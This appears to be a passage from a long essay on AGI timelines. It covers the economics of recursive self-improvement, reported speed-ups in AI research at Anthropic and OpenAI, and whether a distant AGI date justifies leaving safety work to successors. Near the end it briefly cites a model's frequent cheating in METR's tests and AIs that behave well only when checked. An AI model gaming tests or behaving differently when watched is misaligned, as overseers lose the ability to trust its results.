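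For continual learning, we should look for an AI that spends six months in a job and improves about as fast as a person would, without its developer retraining it. It should also do better than a fresh copy of the same model that has only the first one's notes to read. If companies try hard to build this and their systems still need retraining for every new skill in 2030, forecasters who expect AGI soon should move their dates later.

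OpenAI could supply important evidence now by publishing the problems its agents failed to solve. If the failures were spread evenly across mathematics, more computing power might be enough to solve many of them. If they were concentrated where nobody had found a promising approach, that would support Benson-Tilsen's view.

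## Can AI research speed itself up enough to collapse the decades?

A forecast that AGI is 40 years away often means 40 years of research at the speed of human researchers. AI may do much of that work faster, so someone could agree that this much research remains and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

Suppose the speed-up begins five years from now, at the end of 2031, with 35 years of work left.

| Speed-up from year 5 | Total wait | AGI arrives |
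|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | end of 2066 |
| Ten times on half the work | about 24 years | early 2051 |
| Twice on all the work | 22.5 years | mid-2049 |
| Ten times on nine-tenths of the work | about 12 years | mid-2038 |
| Ten times on all the work | 8.5 years | mid-2035 |

Doing half the work ten times as fast saves less time than doing all of it twice as fast, because the other half still takes 17.5 years. Even if AI did its half instantly, the wait would only fall to 22.5 years. The date therefore depends mostly on how much work stays at human speed. (The table assumes that the fast and slow work can't go on at the same time.)

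### When progress feeds on itself

These speed-ups are constant, but better AI might also do better AI research, which would produce still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The *Situational Awareness* chapter "II. From AGI to Superintelligence" predicts that hundreds of millions of AGIs could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

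People now call this *recursive self-improvement*, but METR (2026) notes that they disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any help AI gives to AI research, some only to research without people, and some only to growth that keeps getting faster. An explosion requires the last of these, and economists study it with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

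- *A* is the level AI has reached. It is easiest to think of it as the efficiency of algorithms, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an equally good model.
- *R* is research effort.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises growth by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
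- *β* (beta) measures how much harder improvements become once people have found the easy ones. If it is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

Suppose AI does the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates with no extra people or chips if λ is larger than β, but slows down if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the research. The intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow is therefore not guaranteed.

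Small differences between λ and β greatly change how long growth takes. If A initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year, it takes 6.3 years to grow a thousandfold when λ equals β, 3.4 years when λ is 0.2 larger than β, and 13.6 years when λ is 0.2 smaller.

We can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth. As long as A and R both grow at steady rates, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1, on the border between speeding up and slowing down. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5 times a year for small training runs to ten times a year for all stages of training combined. If research effort tripled each year, those estimates imply ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1,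 so we can't tell from past growth which side of the border we are on.

### The limit on experiments

A company can run many copies of an AI researcher, but each copy needs chips to test its ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

To see how this weakens the loop, suppose research effort combines labour and experiments:

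R ∝ (labour)^α × (computing power for experiments)^(1−α)

If AI supplies labour in proportion to A but the number of chips stays fixed, R grows only as fast as A^α. Progress then accelerates only if αλ is larger than β. Economists often estimate α from labour's share of spending, because a sensible company spends most on whatever helps most. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If α is one third, λ would have to be more than three times β for progress to accelerate, but the highest ratio of λ to β above is 2.1.

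This result isn't decisive. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, though that won't help much if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and nobody knows whether they do. The supply of chips is also growing quickly, and better AI brings in revenue to buy more of them. But this feedback through sales is slower and depends on people outside the laboratories. Local opposition, for example, helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

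The limit could also be tighter than the formula implies. Extra labour may be nearly useless without extra experiments, in which case a million AI researchers would mostly wait for results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Algorithmic progress has been faster in large training runs than in small ones. If new methods only work well at ever larger scales, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

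### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating. This share doesn't measure research speed, and the company said at the time that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

That finding was soon out of date. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR then raised the estimate to 1.9 times by including models that Anthropic hadn't released.

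Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the normal pace. In its share prospectus of 2 November, the company said it might soon reach this threshold. It also admitted it had been slow to notice earlier speed-ups, as IT之家 reports. In the 10 November version, the company said the threshold should count as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

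Anthropic was about to sell shares when it wrote this, but crossing the threshold also commits it to extra safety measures, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's cuts to METR's report by arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

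METR's figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. But as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

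Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If they were accurate, a company moving only twice as fast as before would have sped up just over half of its work by 12 times and left the rest at human speed. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but some of the gap between the 12-fold and twofold figures may well come from work that AI hasn't sped up.

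OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed.

OpenAI's researchers have started to use AI much more. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This spending shows that OpenAI thinks AI is useful, but it doesn't show how much faster the company's research is going.

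Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence against an explosion, because the length of the tasks its agents can reliably complete has grown slowly. This is compatible with METR's finding, since Naam looked at messy research at OpenAI and METR looked mainly at scores on well-specified tasks at Anthropic. As *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* explains, Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its own research, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents do any better on messy work.

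### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. If λ equals β, research effort must also grow by a factor of 2.7 for the loop to sustain itself, or about 15% for each point.

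The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up. That works out to about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. The economists think fourfold is too high, so the true figure is probably below 9%, but they also think each new point helps more than earlier ones did. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both work at METR, say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

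A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose the loop has a fraction *s* of the strength it needs, and staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing as before. In the same model, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − *s*) times its pace without AI's help.

| Strength of the loop (s) | Eventual pace |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| 0.44 | 1.8 times |
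| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 | keeps accelerating |

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to the first row. METR's later finding is hard to reconcile with that estimate. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which implies a strength of about 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% a point gives 0.56. These comparisons are rough because Naam may define strength differently and Anthropic's pace may not have settled yet.

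We would expect a loop with about half the necessary strength to double the pace, so a doubled pace doesn't show that an explosion has begun. At 1.8 times the old pace, 40 years of work would take about 22 years, if the speed-up applied to all of it. But each small improvement matters more as the loop nears full strength. Raising the strength from 0.44 to 0.56 takes the pace from 1.8 to 2.3 times the old one, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.92 would take the pace from 5 to 12.5 times.

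Forecasters surveyed in 2025 considered a large acceleration unlikely. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI was to progress three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029 as it had between 2018 and 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, but the experts barely changed theirs, to 20.5%.

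Extrapolations in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which 22 researchers published on 28 September, suggest that AI could meet that condition by mid-2028. The survey, which had only 18 participants, suggests that even with such an AI, people would still be unsure whether progress would triple in speed.

### Choosing what to try

Toby Ord doubts that automating code and experiments will be enough. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice what is wrong with the whole approach and sometimes invent a new one. He thinks AI hasn't yet shown it can do these things. If progress in AI is mostly *hill-climbing*, making small changes and keeping the ones that help, today's systems might be able to do it. If progress depends on rare ideas, such as building AI out of networks of simple units, faster coding won't bring those ideas much sooner.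 He also thinks progress might level off as the problems get harder, even for an AI with every human research skill. He still considers an intelligence explosion credible, though not the most likely outcome.

The best evidence against Ord is a test in which Anthropic compared AI's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The test involved choosing the next step in an existing project, which is easier than choosing a new direction for the field, and Anthropic ran it itself. Still, AI appears to be improving at the kind of judgement Ord thinks it lacks.

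AI might also make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas. If its ideas work a fifth as often as a good researcher's but it tests ten times as many, it will find twice as many that work. But the extra experiments need computing power, which is already scarce. Good judgement is valuable largely because it reduces the number of experiments needed, so Ord's objection and the shortage of chips reinforce each other.

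The loop could also run fast without producing AGI if AI researchers improve only the skills that a computer can score. Most skills take practice, and AI companies have no data that would let a model practise most jobs. Simulations may not help, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't judge whether a simulated attempt at it went well.

Ord compares the AI that might result from such a process to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could learn any job but still has to start at the bottom. He thinks the AI might need between six months and 20 years to become as good as senior people, depending on the job. Many copies could share what they learn, but they would still have to wait for slow events, such as business cycles, to happen before they could learn from them.

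Automated researchers might get around this by discovering a method that lets AI learn a job from very little experience and keep learning as it works. Cunningham and colleagues think even a system that optimizes only for benchmark scores could find such a method. How likely that is depends on how many major ideas are still missing.

### What would settle the question

AI companies already have most of the data needed to estimate λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much computing power they have used to train each model since 2024, and how much of their research budget they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI released figures in November on how much better its models had become at predicting text during the first stage of training, and called on other companies to do the same. Such figures would help track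 progress in algorithms, but an AI can get better at predicting text without improving as much at research.

The strength of the loop is harder to measure. A company could randomly give some research teams a new model, leave the others with the previous one, and compare their progress over several months. If each additional index point repeatedly raised research output by more than 15%, Cunningham and colleagues' condition would be met. Asking staff how productive they feel can't replace this trial.

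Companies could test how much the limit on experiments slows research by giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, the shortage of chips is a weak reason to expect a late date.

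To test Ord's objection, a company could give AI and a team of people the same computing power, let each choose its own experiments for a year, and then compare how much each side's best ideas improved a large new model. Repeating this with several teams would make it less likely that one lucky idea decided the result.

The most useful comparison for predicting when AGI will arrive is between AI's progress on tidy tasks and its progress on messy ones. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at twice its old speed through 2027 but AI gets better at long, messy projects no faster than before, AGI could still be decades away. If progress on those projects speeds up too, people who expect AGI in the 2060s should move their dates much earlier, even if they are right about how much work is left.

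## Does a long horizon mean the next generation will lead?

If AGI is 40 to 50 years away, most of the people who work on AI today will have retired before it arrives. Someone who accepts that date might reason like this:

1. AGI will arrive between 2066 and 2076.
2. The decisive work on making it safe will happen shortly before it arrives.
3. The people in charge by then are children today.
4. So the best contribution anyone can make now is to prepare them.

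The middle of that window is 2071. Leaders aged 45 to 60 in that year were born between 2011 and 2026, so the oldest of them are about 15 now. If general AI arrives much earlier, the leaders will be from older generations.

| AGI arrives in | Leaders aged 45 to 60 were born in | Their age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1975–1990 | 36–51 |
| 2045 | 1985–2000 | 26–41 |
| 2057 | 1997–2012 | 14–29 |
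| 2071 | 2011–2026 | 0–15 |

If AGI comes in 2045, Erdil's median date for AI that can do all remote work, most of the people who will be in charge then have already started their careers. The argument that the next generation will lead hardly applies to dates before the 2060s.

Forecasts can also change a lot before a child grows up. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061 to 2042. A child who was ten in 2016 would be 55 in 2061 but 36 in 2042. *Updating my AI timelines* describes a similar change in one person, who had offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon and became known as "a long AI timelines guy", but moved substantially towards earlier dates within a few months.

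### The older claim that it is too early

The next-generation argument is easy to confuse with the claim that work on the dangers of AGI is premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made that claim in 2015, when he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. According to *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), he accepted that killer robots might exist in the far future but saw no realistic path to AI becoming sentient and turning evil.

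A year later Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds answered that it was more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell was among those who had answered more than 25 years, and he still thought the risk was serious. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore climate change.

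Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody would know in advance how long the work would take. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, since nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

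None of this depends on an early date. Russell has written in *Scientific American* that there are "probably decades" to plan for superintelligent machines. According to TIME, his book *Human Compatible* imagines aliens who email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply.

Russell's reply answers people who treat a distant date as a reason to do nothing. It is much less effective against the next-generation argument, because training asteroid engineers is one way of starting now. The asteroid is also an unusually predictable threat, since astronomers could study it for decades and work out when it would hit, whereas nobody can study the AGI of 2069 yet.

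The claim that safety work is premature has lost much of its support because forecasts now put advanced AI sooner. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argues in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics now fall within about three to twenty years. Before ChatGPT, as Ord summarises her essay for Forethought, people with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years and concluded that preparing for it was premature, while people with "short" timelines expected it in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing at once. Many of the former sceptics now give 10 to 20 years.

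Toner's range doesn't include Benson-Tilsen's median, which is still about 2075. But Benson-Tilsen doesn't think safety work is premature either. He wants more people to work on projects that would help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years.

### Why people might prepare successors first

The best support for preparing successors comes from Toby Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argues that we are "nearsighted" about the future, so research on a distant danger can easily be wasted. It may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, others might have done it anyway, or better tools may later make it much easier. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

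The history of AI supports him. In his 2026 essay, Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models, or even the transformer, the design they run on. Nobody in early 2017 could have tested a language model's honesty or looked inside one. A 45-year wait is five times as long. If Benson-Tilsen is right that several deep ideas are missing, the systems of 2071 may have little in common with today's.

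Ord thought some kinds of work were worth more if people did them early:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction. The sooner it changes course, the less effort it wastes.
- *Self-improvement* includes education and better-run organisations, which go on paying off for years.
- *Growth* means using today's work to create more workers later. He guessed that an extra hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred extra hours of later work.

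He thought it quite plausible that growth or a better course could make early work ten times as valuable. The best career advice might therefore change over the decades, from building a movement, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work. This closely resembles the next-generation argument.

Some of these investments have produced results. When Ord first met Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. In 2009, Ord also helped launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined since.

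Benson-Tilsen adds a reason why such slow projects may be short of money. Suppose most funders expect AGI within ten years and are right to do so. If each funder pays only for the few projects at the top of the shared list, a project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 gets nothing. The combined spending is then badly balanced, even though every funder acted on an accurate forecast.

But growth is a weaker reason for a date in the 2070s than it seems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that funding in effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much AI safety research, grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that pace, it would grow more than a millionfold in 45 years, so the growth has to stop long before then. Funding can also fall. The FTX Foundation, a major funder at the time, closed after the cryptocurrency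 exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

Ord expects a movement to level off once it has reached the people most likely to join. If that takes 20 years, an extra recruit in 2026 could make the field noticeably larger in 2035 but hardly change its size in 2071. An early recruit can still affect how good the field is by then, for example by setting high standards of evidence that later members keep.

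Ord's timetable also had an end. He was using a survey that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended putting more effort into growth and course setting "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, with more specific research to follow. Someone who now expects AGI in 2071 could recommend another decade of growth and course setting. But if AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median stays the same number of years away, and if each generation responds by training the next, nobody ever does the more specific research.

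### A late median still leaves early chances

Many of today's researchers could see AGI before they retire, even if the median date is in the 2070s. The table compares two forecasts that each have a median of 47 years. One is the waiting-time model with five missing ideas, and the other assumes the same chance of arrival every year.

| Age now | Years until age 65 | Chance of AGI by then, five ideas | Chance of AGI by then, same chance every year |
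|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 37% | 45% |
| 35 | 30 | 18% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 5% | 26% |
| 55 | 10 | 0.4% | 14% |

A 35-year-old who leaves the whole problem to successors therefore accepts a chance of between one in six and one in three that the successors won't be ready in time. People who expect AGI in the 2070s can reasonably disagree about which column is closer to the truth, since that depends on how confident they are that several ideas are missing.

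These early cases matter more than their probability suggests. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work counts for more. In a note added to the Future of Humanity Institute's copy of his 2014 essay, Ord gives this as a major additional reason to do specific research early and credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt. People born in 2020 can help if AGI comes in 2071, but only people who are already adults can help if it comes in 2035.

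In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) calculated how the value of work aimed at AGI arriving within 20 years compares with that of work aimed at AGI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of work is then worth half as much on a problem that will receive twice as much work.

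Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave him their estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so direct work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as direct work on late arrival. A second version counted only the way that work attracts more work, and assumed that this growth never stops. There the late problem came out ahead, by about one and a half to one.

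Cotton-Barratt says he would hesitate to take these results at face value. The answers varied enormously: in the first calculation, combining the lowest answers to the three questions gives about one-eighth instead of 3.3, and combining the highest gives about 150. The method can still test a late forecast. Benson-Tilsen's odds make early arrival about 0.15 times as likely as late arrival, over slightly shorter periods. With the other two medians unchanged, direct work on early arrival is still worth 2.3 times as much. If the field never grows, the late problem gets only about five times as much work, and the two are worth roughly the same. So even someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's forecast has no clear reason to put everything into preparing successors.

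### Making the next generation cleverer

Benson-Tilsen has a more radical idea for helping successors, which is to enhance human intelligence. He recommends this alongside safety research and a halt to work on more capable AI. He thinks making AGI safe may be too hard for people as they are. If enhanced people could solve the problem and ordinary people can't solve it in time, having enhanced people a year sooner would be worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year.

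One possible method is germline engineering, which changes genes that children inherit. Some people also hope it would offer an alternative to AGI, since many brilliant humans could provide much of what people want from AGI with far less danger.

The timing is difficult even on Benson-Tilsen's forecast. If doctors could do this safely by 2036, which is optimistic, the first children would turn 25 in 2061. They would have about 14 years to do research before his median date for AGI, and would still be too young to run most institutions by then, since they would not turn 45 until 2081. If the plan needed them to have even cleverer children, those children would start work around 2090, by which time he thinks AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, if anyone can find a way to do it.

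If he is right that AGI still needs deep new ideas, enhancement creates another problem. It would produce more people capable of having those ideas, and some of them might use that ability to build AGI. Enhancement would make the world safer only if enough of them chose to work on safety or to leave AGI alone, and the people who started the programme couldn't make that choice for them.

### What successors would inherit

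Nobody can train the leaders of 2071 in AI safety yet, because the oldest are still at school, but people can train their future teachers now. Many of those leaders will be students in 2040, and teachers who are 35 to 60 then are 21 to 46 today. They will need results, methods and a list of things that failed to teach from, and these come from doing research.

Ord made much the same point in 2014. He thought some specific research had to happen early, to show whether the danger was real and to make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. He also thought it would be extremely hard to keep a movement going if the work stayed abstract for long. Although he valued this early research more for its effect on the field than for its direct results, someone still has to do it.

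We already have one long test of leaving the problem to successors. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, clearly described the danger of giving a powerful machine the wrong objective. Anyone who had left the problem to whoever was in charge 45 years later would have been relying on the leaders of 2005. Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that the problem was still unsolved, and in 2019 Russell complained that the field gave very little thought to what would happen if it succeeded. Wiener's warning also shows that some questions outlast particular designs, so early work on them isn't always wasted.

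The next generation will also have to live with decisions people make now. Russell thinks the danger comes from the standard approach to AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have given it. He thinks researchers need to rebuild the field's foundations. If he is right, rebuilding them gets harder with every decade of software, training and careers based on the standard approach.

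The effects of political choices can last just as long. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They may slow China down for now, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. He also worries that if AI safety advocates insist AGI is about to arrive and it doesn't, the public may dismiss the whole subject, and the next generation would inherit a discredited field.

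Some safety work also has to be done in stages, each building on the one before. Ord calls this *serial depth*, and he was less sure of it than of his other points because his examples from business covered only a couple of years. We don't know whether making AGI safe takes 5 years of successive steps or 40. If it takes 40, someone aiming to finish by 2071 has to start by 2031, when the oldest of the people who will lead in 2071 will be 20.

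### Relying on later progress

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) is more optimistic about the future. He accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence but says we can rationally expect a solution, which "will come from progress in AI". He compares the problem to extending the range of electric cars. In 2015 the best Tesla could travel 435 kilometres on one charge, and people could be confident that engineers would reach 600 without knowing exactly how. Capturing a live *Tyrannosaurus* is a different kind of problem, because no existing technology is bringing us closer to it.

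Agar thinks control is like the batteries because AI will learn to act in the world gradually. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* It could name Christchurch as an answer but couldn't plan a trip there. If machines gradually get better at planning and acting, people can correct mistakes while the machines are still clumsy.

Agar was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's call to delay AI, not suggesting that today's researchers leave safety to their children. But anyone who does suggest that needs something like his confidence, and the comparison with batteries gives it only limited support. Carmakers have good reason to fix a short range because it annoys every driver, but an AI that behaves well only when someone is checking can still sell well. Nor do more capable AIs automatically behave better, as GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's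 tests shows. Gradual progress does help people notice such problems, as Agar expects, but someone still has to work on fixing them.

AI may do much of the later research itself, so the next generation may not lead it in the way the argument supposes. By Anthropic's own account, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. By 2071, people might mainly set goals for AI researchers, check their results and decide when to stop them. Technical training would then be less valuable, while judgement, law and public oversight would be more valuable.

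A long horizon could also make the present generation's work more important. If each AI helps to design the next, people could try to keep the whole chain safe by making the first AI researcher trustworthy and ensuring that each one can build a trustworthy successor. A hidden flaw in the first could pass to all the others. If the chain starts with something like today's models, people who are already adults will do the decisive work. If major ideas are still missing, the chain may start much later with a different kind of system, and today's researchers would have less influence over it.

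### What the argument still supports

A date around 2071 is a good reason to train teachers, fund university posts and build public bodies that can keep their expertise for decades. It also favours research questions that don't depend on one AI design, such as how to check the work of a system that knows more than its examiners. These investments would help whoever is in charge, and many would start to be useful well before 2071.

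A long horizon doesn't justify leaving the problem to successors. That would require confidence that AGI won't come early, that the necessary research will fit into the last few years, and that decisions made before then can be undone. Nobody has good grounds for all three. In 2026, Ord made the case for projects that take many years to pay off, but added that "none of this implies we can slack off".

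## What to do now when the date is unknown

Nobody has to settle on one arrival date before choosing a project. The usual method is to estimate how much good the project would do for each date on which AGI might arrive, multiply each estimate by the chance of that date, and add up the results:

value = Σ P(t) × B(t)

P(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t, and B(t) is the project's benefit if it does. B(t) depends on how much of the project is finished by then and on *leverage*, which is how much one unit of work changes the outcome if AGI arrives that year.

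In his essay for Forethought, Ord considers a book that needs about five years to have a real effect, because the author has to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless when it comes too late and fully useful otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be if it were certain to come in time. A project that takes effect immediately has no such reduction, so the book is the better choice if, coming in time, it would do more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much good.

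The sooner someone expects AGI, the better a slow project has to be to justify choosing it over a quick one. The Kokotajlo figures that Ord cites give a 63% chance that AGI arrives before the presidential term that begins in January 2033. A project that produces results only in that term keeps 37% of its value, so it has to be 2.7 times as good as a quick one. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so the multiple would now be higher for him.

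Even a 2.7-fold advantage over the next option is possible, since a person's best option is often several times better. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

These sums slightly undervalue slow projects, because many are useful before they are finished. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complains that people treat a project as worthless unless they can complete it before the median date for AGI. She has seen people drop work that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which turned out to be worse. If a five-year project gains value steadily, and an early AGI is equally likely to interrupt it at any point, an interrupted project still delivers half its value on average. On Ord's odds, the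 project's expected value is then 90% of its full value instead of 80%.

### Whether to plan for early or late arrival

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for AGI arriving soon. He suspects that AI safety specialists have the opposite problem and neglect work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department.

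Benson-Tilsen worries that funders can leave slow projects with nothing even when their shared forecast is right. In an invented example, ten funders have $1 million each. The first million spent on quick projects does 10 units of good, the next does 9, then 8, and so on. The first million spent on slow projects does 6, then 5, then 4. If every funder backs the top-ranked type of project, they all choose quick projects and do 55 units of good in total. Moving $3 million to slow projects would raise the total to 64.

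Funders could avoid this by checking what others have already paid for. But *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes how the neglect of slow projects can sustain itself. People don't propose them because they don't expect to get funding, and funders then see no good ones to support.

Some readers who replied to Ord's essay disagreed with him about the specialists. One argued that most specialists should still concentrate on early arrival, because each person's work has more effect while the field is small and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. This reader also argued that an early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent, and gave even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Another thought that specialists weren't preparing for early arrival even now, because much of their research will be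 useful only if somebody first gives them more time.

We can see what this dispute depends on by adding leverage to the book example. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good if AGI arrives late and *k* units if it arrives early, while a slow project helps only if AGI arrives late. If the chance of early arrival is *p*, the slow project has to do more than

1 + k × p/(1 − p)

units of good in the late case to be the better choice.

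| Chance of early arrival | Equal leverage | Early leverage 3 times as high | Early leverage 10 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Benson-Tilsen, by the end of 2030) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| 20% (Ord, within five years) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% (Ord's critic, within five years) | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 63% (Kokotajlo, before 2033) | 2.7 | 6.1 | 18 |

The four forecasts concern somewhat different events, but they show that someone with Benson-Tilsen's forecast can almost ignore leverage, while for Ord and his critic it matters as much as the forecast. Ord accepts that the present neglect of AI safety raises the value of direct work now, sometimes by more than the risk of finishing too late does, so he and his critic mostly disagree about the size of the effect. Answers from the Oxford researchers whom Cotton-Barratt questioned implied that leverage was about 15 times as high for early arrival,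 but those answers varied enormously.

Work aimed at early arrival could also have less leverage. Benson-Tilsen thinks that if AGI comes within five years, everyone will die, because nobody will have learnt to make it safe by then. If he's right, extra safety research aimed at those years achieves almost nothing. Work has the most leverage when the outcome could still go either way, so the greater danger of early arrival is a reason to work on it only if that danger isn't overwhelming.

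The table also assumes that quick work is just as useful if AGI arrives late. If it is only half as useful, every figure falls by 0.5. Ord's critic thinks work aimed at the next few years would mostly stay useful if AGI came later. That's plausible for a delay of five years, but less so for one of 45.

No one person has to cover every date. A field can satisfy Ord and most of his critics by putting most of its effort into the next ten years and a fixed share into slower work, and each person can then choose the work they do best.

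### Plans that don't need a date

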